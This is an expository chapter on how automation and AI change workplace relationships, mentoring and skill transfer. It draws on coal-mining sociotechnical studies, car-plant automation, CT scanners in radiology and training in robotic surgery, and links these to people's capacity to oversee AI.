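# How automation and AI change workplace ties, mentoring and the passing on of skill

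## How people learn from and rely on each other at work

People learn much of what their jobs require from their coworkers and rely on them to catch mistakes. A workplace tie is a repeated working relationship between two people through which help, information or trust passes. Automation can alter these ties even where it removes no jobs, because it changes who works together and who asks whom for help. The ties also affect how well people can supervise artificial intelligence (AI), because a person must have learned the work to check a machine's version of it.

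Twidale, Wang and Hinn (2005), in *CSC*, describe a small, ordinary exchange. A worker needed to know how to attach a document to an email. The colleague who explained it also covered which mailing lists to send the document to and where to find them on the intranet. The conversation then turned to who was on which list, which touched on working relations and office politics. Twidale and colleagues observed workplaces that included a large financial institution and a university library's help desk. Nearly all the problems they saw involved more than one program, so no single program's manual would have solved them.

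Asking a colleague in this way is help-seeking. When the help continues over time and comes from someone with more experience, it is mentoring, whether or not that person is called a mentor. In *Learning in the Professional Workplace*, Eraut, Steadman and colleagues observed and interviewed 16 trainee accountants, 34 graduate engineers and 40 newly qualified nurses, visiting each twice, several months apart. According to *In at the deep end*, a Tes article on the research, beginners learned more from working alongside others and asking questions than from a designated mentor, who might not work the same shift. *Early career learning at work* (2004), from the same line of research, describes this learning as a by-product of working, separate from formal training and coaching. Employers don't budget for it as training, so they can lose it without intending to.

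People who give help can also learn from those who ask for it. In another exchange that Twidale and colleagues recorded, a designer called Jared asked Sue for help with a drawing problem. He opened the specifications to show her, with a function she had never used, and she stopped him to ask how he had done it. Sue then solved his problem. She had also learned a technique that she would not have come across if Jared had found his answer elsewhere.

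### Skill that people cannot put into words

Some of the knowledge people share in these exchanges is unwritten but easy to state, such as who is on a mailing list. Tacit knowledge is harder to pass on. It is skill that a person can use but cannot fully put into words, and people learn it mostly by practice and by watching others. The usual account of the idea comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts from "things that we know but cannot tell", such as how to keep one's balance on a bicycle. A cyclist pays attention to the ride and relies on many small muscular acts without attending to them. Focusing on those acts spoils the performance, just as a player who looks at the bat instead of the ball misses the stroke.

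Polanyi argues that people can teach skills they cannot fully put into words only because the pupil discovers what the instructions leave out. Medical students can read the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but the knowledge is useless until they learn to apply it at the bedside, which on Polanyi's account takes practice under a teacher. According to a passage in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, an apprentice who watches and copies a master picks up even rules "not explicitly known to the master himself".

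Polanyi concedes that motion studies can identify some of the movements that make up a skill, which can help in training, although a learner who has mastered the separate movements must still work out how to combine them. Tacitness is therefore a matter of degree. Measurement can turn part of a skill into instructions or a program, leaving the rest to be learned the old way, if that is still possible.

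### Learning by taking part

In *Situated Learning*, Lave and Wenger (1991) call the old way of learning on the job "legitimate peripheral participation". Newcomers take a real but limited part in the work of a group of practitioners, and their part grows. Most of the book's cases come from other researchers' fieldwork, but Lave studied the Vai and Gola tailors of West Africa herself. Apprentices there spent five years on average in shops where they could watch masters, journeymen and other apprentices make whole garments. They learned the production steps in reverse, starting with buttons and hems, then sewing, and only later cutting the cloth. Handling nearly finished trousers shows beginners how the pieces fit together, and mistakes with buttons cost much less than mistakes in cutting.

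Navigators whom the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied on a US Navy ship learned by the same gradual route, and it helped them to catch errors. Bringing the ship into harbour took six people. A novice began by reading the depth sounder or taking bearings on landmarks, then moved position by position towards the chart on which the team plotted the ship's place. The readings followed the same path, so whoever worked at the chart had already done the jobs that supplied them, and most of the team knew how to do the simplest tasks. Hutchins held that this overlap had an important effect on the team's ability to detect, diagnose and correct errors.

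Oversight capacity is the corresponding ability of people and organisations to understand an AI system's work, notice errors, and correct or stop it. If software, rather than a colleague, chose the mailing lists in the email example, a person would need to have picked up the politics of those lists, and not only pressed "send", to spot a bad choice.

European law now contains a version of this requirement. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers of high-risk systems to supply them in a form that lets human overseers understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop the system. For the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The rule mainly concerns what a system must make possible,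 rather than where overseers acquire their judgment.

Researchers differ on how much of that judgment depends on one person. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts four requirements for an effective overseer, all of which describe an individual: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, self-control, which an exhausted overseer lacks, and the motivation to do the job properly. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, also require authority, skill and willingness, but they add coordination, because oversight often spreads across several people and levels. In their example of a hospital that uses AI to find bleeding in head scans, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses and needs channels of communication with the front-line radiologists. On this second view, ties between colleagues are part of how AI is checked, as well as how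 the checkers learned their trade.

### Strong and weak ties

Ties differ in strength, and a technology may break one kind while leaving another intact. Granovetter (1973), in *The Strength of Weak Ties*, defines the strength of a tie as a combination of the time two people spend on it, its emotional intensity, how much they confide in each other, and the services they exchange. Two people who share a desk for years usually have a strong tie, while a nurse and a pharmacist she phones now and then might have a weak one.

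Granovetter argues that a bridge, meaning a tie that is the only path between two people, is almost always a weak tie. Suppose Ana has strong ties to both Ben and Carla. Ben and Carla will probably meet, because each spends so much time with Ana. (If she is with Ben 60% of the time and with Carla 40%, and the two are independent, all three are together 24% of the time.) They will probably also get on, since people with strong ties tend to be alike. Granovetter deliberately exaggerates this tendency by assuming that two such strong ties always produce at least a weak tie between Ben and Carla. Ana's tie to Ben then cannot be a bridge, because Carla also connects them. A strong tie could be a bridge only if neither person had any other strong tie, which is unlikely in a network of any size. A rumour that passes only between close friends keeps returning to the same few people, while acquaintances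 carry it into new groups.

The evidence for Granovetter's argument was respectable but thin. In an analysis of 651 maps of who chose whom, the pattern that the argument rules out appeared less often than chance would predict in 90% of them. Granovetter admitted that the direct evidence was "less comprehensive than one might hope". The argument is also about how information and influence spread. Tacit skill, which takes long hours together to learn, probably passes better between people with strong ties. A workplace can therefore lose its apprenticeships while news still spreads, or keep them while news stops spreading, and a count of messages or meetings would not show which had happened.

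### Four questions about a new technology

What a technology does to a tie depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Does the worker still need another person to finish the task?
2. Can a beginner still see and try expert work?
3. Is there time to talk?
4. Who is still employed to teach and learn?

Lave and Wenger's one detailed failure, the training of butchers in American supermarkets around 1970, shows how the questions work.

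The first is about interdependence, or how much one worker needs another to finish a task. Interdependence gives people a reason for contact but doesn't determine what kind of contact they have. Managers usually put a new apprentice on the automatic wrapping machine, where the apprentice still needed the journeymen, the qualified cutters, to supply the meat. But the meat arrived on trays, which people can pass to each other while hardly speaking.

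In some shops, apprentice butchers working at the machine could not see the journeymen cut meat. One apprentice, told to take some badly arranged trays back to the cutting room, was frightened to go in, saying, "I feel so out of place there." Workers do not always need to share a room to see each other's work. *Peer Interaction Effectively, yet Infrequently, Enables Programmers to Discover New Tools* (Murphy-Hill and Murphy, 2010) reproduces a chat between two programmers who were editing the same file from different computers. One saw some text change on the screen, asked what the other had just done, and learned a command he later found very useful. Beginners need practice as much as observation, and apprentice butchers got more practice at cutting in poor neighbourhoods, where a spoiled cut cost the shop less. If a machine takes over the part of a job on which beginners used to practise,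 the result may be deskilling, which means both that workers lose a skill they had and that newcomers fail to acquire it.

Talking at work takes time away from other tasks. The supermarket managers kept journeymen on short, repetitive tasks because every hour of teaching raised the immediate cost of selling meat. Twidale and colleagues argue more generally that learning needs some slack, because explaining and practising slow the work now to improve it later. Algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, pace, monitor or assess work, can remove that slack even where people still work side by side.

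A halt to hiring can stop the training of people who keep their jobs. An apprentice left the wrapping machine only when another apprentice arrived to take it over. If none came, the same person might wrap meat for years.

A technology preserves a tie between two people when conditions still allow help, information or trust to pass between them. It dissolves the tie when it changes one or more of those conditions so that this exchange stops. Many cases lie in between, and some technologies create new ties. A technology can also preserve some ties while dissolving others. The wrapping machine, together with the shop's layout and the manager's accounts, cut apprentices off from the journeymen, but it kept a tie between each apprentice and the next, who had to learn to wrap. The same test applies to a surgical robot that leaves a trainee less to do, and to an AI assistant in an office, meaning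 a system that supports a worker who still does the task and is responsible for it.

Losing a tie at work sometimes does little harm. Lave and Wenger cite apprentices in high-steel construction whom older workers hazed so roughly that it held back their learning. Imitating a master, which Polanyi thought must be partly uncritical, passes on bad habits as readily as good ones. Help can also be a nuisance. Twidale and colleagues watched schoolchildren around a classroom computer give advice that the player sometimes ignored or rejected. Among the 18 programmers in Murphy-Hill and Murphy's interviews, learning from a colleague nearly always meant interrupting one. They rated it an effective way to discover new tools, but seven of them did it only one to four times a year. A machine that answers routine questions might therefore remove many contacts with little loss, but it might also remove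 useful ones, since the question about the email attachment was routine too.

### How researchers study workplace ties

In an ethnography, a researcher spends a long time watching and talking to the people under study. Julian Orr studied Xerox repair technicians this way and, according to Books in Progress, found that they solved their most baffling faults through discussion, especially by telling "war stories" about earlier repairs. In a survey, many people answer the same questions, and the quality of the answers depends on their memory and candour. Interviews have the same weakness, so Murphy-Hill and Murphy gave their programmers a list of tools to jog their memories.

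Other designs aim to isolate the effect of a technology. A randomised experiment assigns the technology at random, so the groups differ at the outset only by luck. Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in a group that got the technology with the change in a group that did not. If weekly questions to colleagues fall from ten to six in an office with the technology and from ten to nine in one without it, the estimated effect is a fall of three, assuming that questions would have changed by the same amount in both offices without the technology. An intention-to-treat effect is the effect of offering people a technology, averaged over those who used it and those who did not, so it usually understates the effect on users.

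Comparing workers who have an AI assistant with colleagues who don't can understate how much the technology changes workplace ties, because each tie involves two people. If one colleague gets an assistant and stops asking questions, the other, who has no assistant, receives fewer of them. Both now have less contact than before, so the difference between them is smaller than the change itself. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving the technology to whole teams or sites at a time.

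## Coal mines and car engine plants, 1949 to 1963

British coal mines gave researchers an early chance to study the effects of a technology that reorganised whole work groups at once. In 1949 Eric Trist of the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations began studying mining crews with Ken Bamforth, a former miner. In *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting* (1951), they argued that mechanised mining had broken up the small groups on which safety and output depended.

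### From pairs of miners to three shifts

Under the older methods, two miners usually worked a short stretch of coal together. They cut the coal with picks, shovelled it into tubs and propped up the roof as they advanced. Each man could do every part of the job. The two chose each other, agreed a price with management and set their own pace, an arrangement that Trist and Bamforth called "responsible autonomy". They needed little outside coordination, because a man who cut badly had to deal with the result himself. A newcomer working beside an experienced miner could watch the whole job and try each part of it.

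Conveyor belts made it practical to work a much longer face, which is the exposed wall of coal that miners cut. In north-west Durham, where a seam had once held a honeycomb of short faces, a "longwall" ran straight for 80 to 100 yards. About 40 men worked a pair of these faces in a daily cycle of three shifts:

1. **Cutting.** Cuttermen ran an electric machine along the bottom of the coal to undercut it. Scufflers cleared out the cut, and a driller prepared the coal for the explosives that broke it from the face.
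2. **Filling.** Fillers shovelled the loose coal onto the conveyor and set roof supports as they cleared the face.
3. **Pulling and stonework.** Pullers moved the conveyor and steel supports forward, while stonemen extended the tunnels that led to the face.

Miners now depended on more people than before, but many of those people worked other shifts. If the cuttermen left coal behind, the fillers had to dig it out, and if the fillers didn't finish, the pullers couldn't move the conveyor. *The Stress of Isolated Dependence*, the title of an anthology chapter on the filling shift, describes this position well. Each filler had his own length of face to clear, but whether he could clear it depended partly on the men who had worked earlier shifts.

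According to Trist and Bamforth, the fillers came to help one another only within small informal groups, which left some men with nobody to turn to. Shifts blamed one another for bad work and could not easily settle the matter because the men seldom met. Miners also took days off to relieve the strain, which left more work for those who turned up. But Trist and Bamforth had no group of miners who used the same machines but organised the work differently, so they could not separate the effect of the longwall from that of dividing the work into single tasks.

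### The same machines under two organisations

Trist later made that comparison with Gurth Higgin, Hugh Murray and Alec Pollock. *Alternative Work Organizations*, a revision of two chapters from their book *Organizational Choice* (1963), compares two longwall teams in the same seam at neighbouring pits. The teams used the same cutting technology and similar haulage, and had the same set of jobs to fill.

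One team had the usual "conventional" organisation, with 14 separate groups that were each responsible for one main task and paid separately for it. In the other team, called "composite", the men had formed a single group, shared their pay equally, and rotated between tasks and shifts by a system they had devised. When they finished a task early, they started on the next one. Miners in the conventional team could not do this because the next task belonged to another group.

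| | Conventional | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Face workers | 38 | 41 |
| Main tasks each man worked at, on average | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Groups each man worked with, on average | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| Output per man per shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 67–78% | 95% |
| Cycles behind schedule at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Absence, as a share of possible shifts | 20.0% | 8.2% |

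The difference in raw output exaggerates the advantage of composite work. The composite team had 26 inches of coal to work and the conventional team 21, although the thicker coal had more stone mixed in. The composite team's haulage also broke down less often. Trist and colleagues estimated what each face could have produced. Allowing fully for the haulage, they put the conventional team at 78% of its potential and the composite team at 95%. This reduces the composite team's lead from about half to about a fifth.

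On the conventional face, men made work for one another. Cuttermen, paid by the yard, did not mind leaving coal for the fillers to dig out. Fillers, paid by the ton, gave little thought to how their roof supports would affect the pullers. The pullers left old supports in the path of the cutting machine. Miners spent 32% of their time at the face on such extra work or on delays, and Trist and colleagues judged only 7 percentage points of this unavoidable. Nobody objected much, because management paid for the extra work. On the composite face, the men would have shared the cost of any extra work they caused, and such work took up less than 1% of their time.

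The ties between the men also differed. Miners called a workmate a "marrow", and on the conventional face marrows in the same task group trusted and supported one another but were suspicious of everyone else. Because the groups were small, a man distrusted most of the others at the face. On the composite face, all the men were marrows. The whole team could also share the hard work when the roof was bad or the floor uneven, while on the conventional face the same group had to put up with it. Trist and colleagues thought this explained much of the difference in absence. Absence without a stated reason was more than ten times as high on the conventional face, and absence through accidents was about twice as high.

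Composite work also changed who could correct a problem. When a cycle fell behind on the conventional face, only management could respond, usually by paying pullers to finish the filling and then sending more men to finish the pulling. The deputies, who were the first-line supervisors, spent much of their time on breakdowns and on a price list of 170 items, compared with seven in the composite agreement. On the composite face, the team caught up by itself and the deputies had more time for safety and preventing trouble, though at first a number of them felt that their jobs had vanished. Like the navigators Hutchins studied, the composite miners knew the jobs that came before and after their own, which helped them judge how much a late shift could reasonably make up.

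Miners treated one another differently in the two teams even though both used longwall machinery, so the machinery alone did not determine how they behaved. Researchers later found a similar difference between hospitals that had installed identical scanners. The longwall machinery still mattered because it created a long chain of tasks that somebody had to coordinate, but miners could do much of the coordinating themselves if their pay and jobs gave them reason to.

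These studies were the start of sociotechnical theory. In *Socio-Technical Approach*, another chapter of the coal research, Trist and colleagues credit the 1951 study with the idea of treating each production unit as one system with a technical and a social side. This led to the practical advice to design the two sides together, instead of choosing the machine and then fitting people around it. Tavistock researchers took the approach to Indian textile mills and, between 1959 and 1971, to Norwegian paper, metal and chemical plants, according to the STS Roundtable's *Our Evolving Heritage of STS Perspectives*.

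### Objections to the coal studies

The main comparison is weak because it involved only one conventional face and one composite face. Trist and colleagues accepted that some conventional teams would outperform some composite ones, and claimed only to have established "the direction, if not the magnitude" of the difference. Even the direction is open to some doubt, because with one team of each kind, a good crew or a good supervisor could have produced a gap unrelated to how the work was organised.

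Mine managers raised a different objection. They had thought of the conventional face as a normal, regular producer, but when they saw the results, some called it a special case. Several faces in that part of the pit were close to the boundary, they said, so the company had spent little on maintaining them. The researchers then visited the newer faces the managers were counting on. Haulage problems were less common there, but fillers still left coal behind, though less often.

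Several features of composite work might have raised output or reduced absence, and it is hard to tell which did. The composite miners had chosen their own team, shared one pay packet and rotated between jobs, and up to 42% of their potential earnings depended on output. Men who chose one another may also have been better or more willing miners to begin with.

A second comparison partly answers this. Trist and colleagues studied two composite teams on adjacent panels (pairs of faces) in one pit. Both teams had chosen their own members, used the same equipment and worked under the same pay agreement. On Panel 1, men mostly kept to one main task and one workplace, while on Panel 2 they moved freely between tasks and groups. Panel 2 consistently extracted 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal, a difference of only 20 to 30 tons a week. Its advantage was clearer when the coal thinned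 and each man had more stone to shift. Single days off then doubled on Panel 1 but did not change on Panel 2.

When delays left a backlog, each shift on Panel 1 tried to clear all of it before handing over, however tired the men were. On Panel 2 the men had worked all the shifts and knew what each could manage, so they spread the catching up over two or three shifts. Rotation therefore seems to have protected the miners from strain more than it raised output. Both panels had the same form of pay, so the result also suggests that shared pay did not fully explain the earlier gap, though how much it contributed is unclear.

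Free movement had limits, even on Panel 2. When conditions became dangerous, the team put only its most experienced men on the crucial jobs. Substitutes never worked on cutting or pulling, or where the roof was bad. Less experienced regulars worked where a mistake would do less harm to the cycle, much as Lave's apprentice tailors began with buttons.

Substitutes also carried the method from one team to another. When one face of Panel 1 took on a 20-man team, 16 of its members had already filled in on Panel 2 and knew something of its system, according to Trist, Higgin and colleagues in another chapter of the research. They had also worked together on a shorter face, where they had plenty of chances to talk. The team rotated tasks and shifts from the start. This is good evidence that people can pass on a way of organising work through ordinary contact, but it weakens the comparison between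 the panels, because part of the less flexible panel had borrowed from the more flexible one.

The subtitle of *Organizational Choice* refers to the "loss, rediscovery and transformation" of a work tradition. In *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working in the British Coal Mining Industry*, Allsop and Wray later argued that the tradition was more persistent than this suggests. In their account, miners kept control over their own groups through new machinery and repeated changes to the payment system. They lost it only when management imposed full automation, with surveillance that made the miners' work visible from outside. Allsop and Wray emphasize power, particularly who gets to define relationships at work.

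The two accounts are partly compatible. The composite miners built a self-managing group around longwall machinery. But management and the union took a year to negotiate the agreement, and Trist and colleagues thought the talks might easily have failed without support from higher management. Sociotechnical theory can describe a better arrangement for the miners, but whether they get it depends on what managers will accept and what workers can insist on.

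### Automated engine plants

Car makers in the 1950s automated engine production with transfer machines, which move an engine block from one machining station to the next without anyone lifting it. On one Chevrolet engine line, a worker stood by each of about 18 machines to change the tools. The sociologist William Faunce studied workers who had moved to automated engine plants. In his 1958 article *Automation in the automobile industry*, he wrote that they had less chance to talk because of the distance between stations, the constant attention the machines required, and the noise.

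A company can remove some of these obstacles by moving stations closer together or muffling a machine. The need for constant attention is harder to remove because it comes from the job itself. A worker who has to watch a machine all the time can't spend long explaining something to a beginner.

*The Human Side of Robotics* (Argote, Goodman and Schkade, 1983) cites earlier research by Whyte, who found that automation reduced workers' opportunities to interact with coworkers. It also cites Williams and Williams, who observed that new technologies often required more coordination between production workers and support staff. A worker might therefore talk less to the next operator and more to the person who repairs the machine. In News & Letters' *Workers Battle Automation* (1960), a political pamphlet from Detroit, one heading in the car workers' accounts is "The Loneliness of It". Isolation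 is also a concern at robotic picking stations in warehouses today.

Holland (1967), in *Work Ecology, Technical Relations and Social Interaction in an Automobile Plant*, analysed interviews with 306 workers at a car factory in Lansing, Michigan. Neither the talk that a task required nor the talk that workers chose to have had a statistically significant link to satisfaction with the work environment. Workers with more contact tended, if anything, to like their jobs slightly less, but they took a greater part in their union. The sample contained a disproportionate number of skilled workers, and one round of interviews cannot show whether contact led to union activity or the other way round. Still, the study suggests that a survey of job satisfaction could miss a loss of workplace ties that affects what workers can do together.

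Different kinds of automation also had different effects. Shepard's 1968 thesis, *Man-Machine Relationships, Attitudes Toward Work and Meanings in the Work Role*, which Faunce supervised, compared craftsmen and assembly-line workers in the car industry with workers who monitored automated equipment in oil refineries. The assembly-line workers felt less control over their work than either of the other groups, and had less sense of how their jobs fitted in with other people's. Because all the workers who monitored automated equipment were in the oil industry, the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of automation from that of the industry, but it counts against a general rule that more automation means more alienation.

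The word "automation" was part of the difficulty. Williamson (1968), in *Theoretical issues in the study of automation*, complained that researchers drew general conclusions from machines that had little in common. An engineer at an automation company told Williamson that transfer lines did not count as automation, because they made no decisions.

The difference between the machines may also explain why the coal results do not easily apply to engine plants. Trist and colleagues limited their conclusion to work in which the tasks depend on one another and the workers can swap them. Longwall mining met both conditions, and a miner who finished early could help another. On an engine line, the transfer machine connected one station to the next. Rotating the operators would have taught them more of the process, but they would still have been too far apart to talk and unable to leave their machines.

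## Hospital scanners and surgical robots: who gets to practise

Hospital staff are less free than the composite miners to take over one another's jobs, because some tasks require a doctor. Stephen Barley studied two Massachusetts hospitals as they installed computed tomography (CT) scanners, which combine X-rays into cross-sectional images of the body. With ordinary X-rays, technologists ran the machine and radiologists, who are doctors, interpreted the pictures. CT made this division less clear, because knowing how to run the scanner was harder to separate from knowing how to read its images.

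Barley watched both radiology departments before the scanners arrived and for almost nine months afterwards. He published the results in 1986 in an article later reprinted in a book as *Technology as an occasion for structuring* (2010). Black, Carlile and Repenning (2004) re-examined his observations in *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* to ask which kinds of expertise had mattered.

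### The same scanner in two hospitals

The hospital that Barley called Suburban started with one radiologist and four technologists. The radiologist and two technologists had used CT before. Technologists asked about a step before they reached it, and explained their choices to the radiologist without prompting. He told them how he wanted a scan done and often explained why. By the end of the third week, they were working on problems together.

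At the other hospital, Urban, both of the first radiologists knew CT, but none of the eight technologists had ever used a body scanner. The radiologists gave orders, usually without explaining them. They took over the controls and sometimes contradicted themselves. The technologists could find no method in the orders, so they kept asking what to do next. The radiologists took these constant questions as a sign that the technologists weren't trying to learn, and assumed still more control.

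After four weeks, Urban's radiologists tried to make the technologists more independent by staying in their own office. But the technologists had never heard the reasons behind the radiologists' orders, so being alone with the scanner did not help them. They went to the office to ask for directions and got derisive answers. Two weeks later the radiologists returned to the scanner, and the old pattern resumed.

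Both hospitals later brought in radiologists with no CT experience, Suburban on day 21 and Urban on day 105. At Suburban, technologists ended up discreetly teaching the doctors. Some radiologists even asked them what a scan showed, although interpreting scans was supposed to be the doctors' job. The radiologists worried about making a serious mistake, blamed technologists for equipment faults, and eventually withdrew to their office, leaving the technologists to make the routine decisions. At Urban, the new radiologists asked for help more readily, and the two groups ran scans together, each taking directions from the other. Urban had also moved out the four technologists the doctors considered least competent.

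Black and colleagues explain the early difference by a loop in which knowledge leads to practice and practice adds to knowledge. People learn to run a scanner by running it, and the radiologists decided who ran it. In their computer model, radiologists leave a procedure to the technologists if the technologists know it, and do it themselves if only the radiologists know it. Procedures that are new to everyone go mostly to whichever group already knows more. Urban's technologists started with no CT experience, so they got little practice and learned little. At Suburban, both groups started with some knowledge and added to it. Black and colleagues designed the model around Barley's observations, so its match with those observations is not an independent test.

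To explain why Suburban's good start ended so badly, Black and colleagues add a second kind of knowledge, the ability to diagnose from the images. Skill at running the scanner doesn't explain it, because the later staffing change put inexperienced radiologists beside technologists who knew the machine at both hospitals. Radiologists had the credentials to diagnose and technologists had no formal way to learn how, so a technologist who interpreted a scan threatened the radiologist's standing. Once Suburban's radiologists had withdrawn, they learned less about the scanner, and the technologists no longer saw how their images contributed to a diagnosis. Each group could still do its own work but was probably less able to spot the other's mistakes.

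The statistical part of Barley's case is open to dispute. He measured the share of operating decisions that radiologists made, and concluded that Suburban handed more of them to technologists than Urban did. Hunter (2010), in *Same technology, different outcome*, re-analysed the data with a different transformation of the shares, a curve instead of a straight line, and fewer separate phases. On these assumptions, the two departments did not hand over decisions at different rates. This weakens the claim that one technology produced two different structures. Barley's descriptions of the daily exchanges don't depend on the statistics, although they come from only two departments.

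### Open surgery and the robot console

In later work on radiology departments, Barley proposed that a technology first changes the tasks within a job, then the relations between people in different jobs, and eventually the organisation's wider social networks. Surgical robots fit the first two steps well, because they changed what the surgeon's assistant had to do.

In open surgery, the surgeon cuts the patient open and works by hand. This takes "four hands and two people" most of the time, the management researcher Matt Beane said in UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020). The second person is usually a resident, a doctor in specialist training. A surgical robot has four arms that hold the instruments, and one surgeon can control them all from a console several feet from the patient. The resident may hold a tool that clears smoke and fluid, or may only watch.

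Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2018; in print 2019) examined how robotic surgery affected training. Beane spent two years comparing open and robotic surgery at five hospitals, then interviewed people at 13 other leading teaching hospitals in the United States. According to SurgRob's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022), which reprints his account, he watched 94 operations totalling 478 hours. The interviews were with senior surgeons and with residents whom those surgeons rated as either high performers or average.

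*Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) follows a senior resident, Kristen, through the same kind of prostate operation in open and robotic surgery. In the open version, she wheels the patient in at 6:30 in the morning and leads most of the work while the senior surgeon guides her, his hands beside hers. She has closed the patient by 8:15 and has let a junior resident put in the last line of stitches, so both trainees get practice.

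Six months later, Kristen takes another patient in at 6:30 for robotic surgery. The senior surgeon attaches the robot's arms, sits down at the console and does nearly everything himself. The operation lasts four hours, and Kristen will be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes. If she makes a mistake, he can take back control by tapping a screen, in front of everyone in the room.

The open operation took 105 minutes, including the preparation, so Kristen's practice fell to about a seventh at best. In Robohub's *Beyond safety* (2015), Beane estimates a ten- to twenty-fold reduction across his sites as a whole. InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well in Robotic Surgery* reports that residents sometimes got only five or ten minutes at the controls, so the two figures are compatible. But the comparison is rough, and Beane concentrated on urology and on a single robot, Intuitive's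 da Vinci.

Senior surgeons had good reasons to keep the controls. Beane watched an expert remove possibly cancerous lymph nodes in ten minutes, and on another day watched a resident struggle with the same task for forty. The senior surgeon is responsible for the patient's safety in either case. In open surgery, the surgeon needs a second pair of hands and so puts up with a slow resident. At the console, the surgeon can operate without the resident's help, so letting the resident practise becomes a favour.

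A US limit on residents' working hours, which cut their week from 120 hours to 80, had already reduced the number of operations they took part in. The limit applied to both open and robotic surgery, so it can't explain the gap between them. *Is Robotic Surgery Highlighting Critical Gaps in Resident Training?* (2018) points out that the robot puts distance between trainer and trainee and makes the surgeon less dependent on assistants.

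The robot made surgeons depend more on some other colleagues. A surgeon at the console can't see most of the patient's body and won't know that a robotic arm has hit the patient's head unless someone says so. Scrub technicians, who prepare patients and pass instruments, can see the whole scene, and the best of them have watched thousands of operations. Some residents took technical questions straight to them, often without the senior surgeon's knowledge. Factory automation had similarly shifted contact towards support staff.

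### How a minority of residents learned

Some residents became competent anyway. Beane calls their methods "shadow learning" because they bent the norms of medical training and happened mostly out of view. He found three main practices.

- **Premature specialisation.** Some residents concentrated on robotics from medical school onwards, at the expense of general training. They looked for research projects and mentors who could get them access to the robot.
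- **Abstract rehearsal.** Others spent their spare time on simulators and videos. One resident had watched an hour-long recording of a single procedure perhaps 200 times.
- **Undersupervised struggle.** Residents also found operations that they could perform near the limit of their ability with little supervision. Some worked for star surgeons who were in charge of several operations at once and came in only for the hardest part. Urology residents rotated into departments where the senior surgeons knew less about the robot than they did.

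Hospitals neither punished nor forbade these practices, but the practices carried risks. When a robotic operation goes wrong, for instance when the surgeon nicks a vein, the team may have to detach the robot quickly and open the patient up. Surgeons who specialised too early may be badly prepared for this. Oversight in surgery includes the ability to stop the machine and take over by hand, which depends on practice that the robot has made scarcer. Patients were also at risk when residents operated under senior surgeons who were less able to notice poor robotic work.

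Other residents probably got less access to the console. A resident who was fluent on the simulator could impress a senior surgeon, who might then allow them more time on the robot. Those who started ahead would get more practice and move further ahead, much as the radiologists did at Urban. Beane estimated that at most one in five residents at top institutions succeeded at robotic surgery. He said many of the others finished training with a licence to use the robot but without crucial skills. He also links shadow learning to a supply of experts that was falling relative to demand.

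Good results for today's patients don't rule out a loss of this kind. Beane's doctoral thesis, *Operating in the shadows*, compared surgery using well-maintained robots with surgery using an unreliable one. Patients did just as well with the unreliable robot because the staff worked around its faults. A hospital that looked only at patients' results would have missed how much those results depended on the staff's skill.

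How much residents practised depended on the hospital as well as the robot. Surgeons at middle-tier hospitals were under less pressure to finish quickly, so they were more willing to let a resident take the controls. Beane cites a parallel from investment banking, where Callen Anthony found that one firm had juniors pull reports from valuation software and pass them to senior partners, who did the analysis alone. One group ignored this division of work and kept working together. The work was slower and included mistakes that were hard to catch, but the juniors learned how to value a company. The group also discovered that different software packages could produce valuations of the same company that were billions of dollars apart, which might never have emerged if the juniors had only passed on the reports.

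### Simulators, second consoles and training rules

A simulator lets a resident practise without endangering a patient or slowing down a surgeon. At Beane's sites, though, the da Vinci simulator often ran only on the real console, so residents had to wait until an operating room was empty, which usually meant staying into the evening. Some senior surgeons also complained that the simulators included too few of the ways an operation can go wrong. Public videos had a similar weakness, since people tended to post operations that went well. Neither method taught residents much about recovering from an error, which is one of the most important things a surgeon learns.

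Later surveys suggest access is still patchy. *Robotic Surgical Training in the Northern Deanery*, a survey of 60 trainees in northern England, found that only 35% had completed the console simulation modules. On average, the trainees had assisted at the patient's bedside in 25 robotic operations and done at least part of the console work in four. The median for console work was zero, so at least half had never operated at the console. *Robotic surgery across surgical specialties*, a survey of 735 trainees and young surgeons in Italy, found that 42% had no usable simulation software. Two-thirds nevertheless said experienced surgeons offered adequate tutoring, with the share ranging from 87% in obstetrics and gynaecology to 54% in general surgery.

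In 2009 Intuitive introduced another remedy, a second console that lets a trainee control the same robot. The senior surgeon can hand over the instruments and take them back. Beane saw no notable increase in the time residents spent operating at hospitals that had a second console. *Comparing Single and Dual Console Systems in the Robotic Surgical Training*, a pilot survey of gynaecology residents, also found that training was comparable with and without one, although few people responded.

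Some of the evidence is positive. *Overview of dual console robotic training for surgical residents*, a systematic review, includes a programme that trained 15 people on dual consoles over four years. The trainees were more satisfied because they got more console time and skipped the usual period of working only at the bedside. The review also covers a simulation with 40 novice medical students, in which those on dual consoles tied knots no faster than those on single ones. That trial tested speed at a simple task, so it provides little evidence on whether a second console leads surgeons to share an operation.

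A second console makes it easier to hand over control, but the surgeon still doesn't need the resident's help. This may be why some hospitals leave it unused. In *Robotic thoracic surgery training in the UK and Republic of Ireland*, 43% of trainees in departments that used robots had no second console or said nobody used it.

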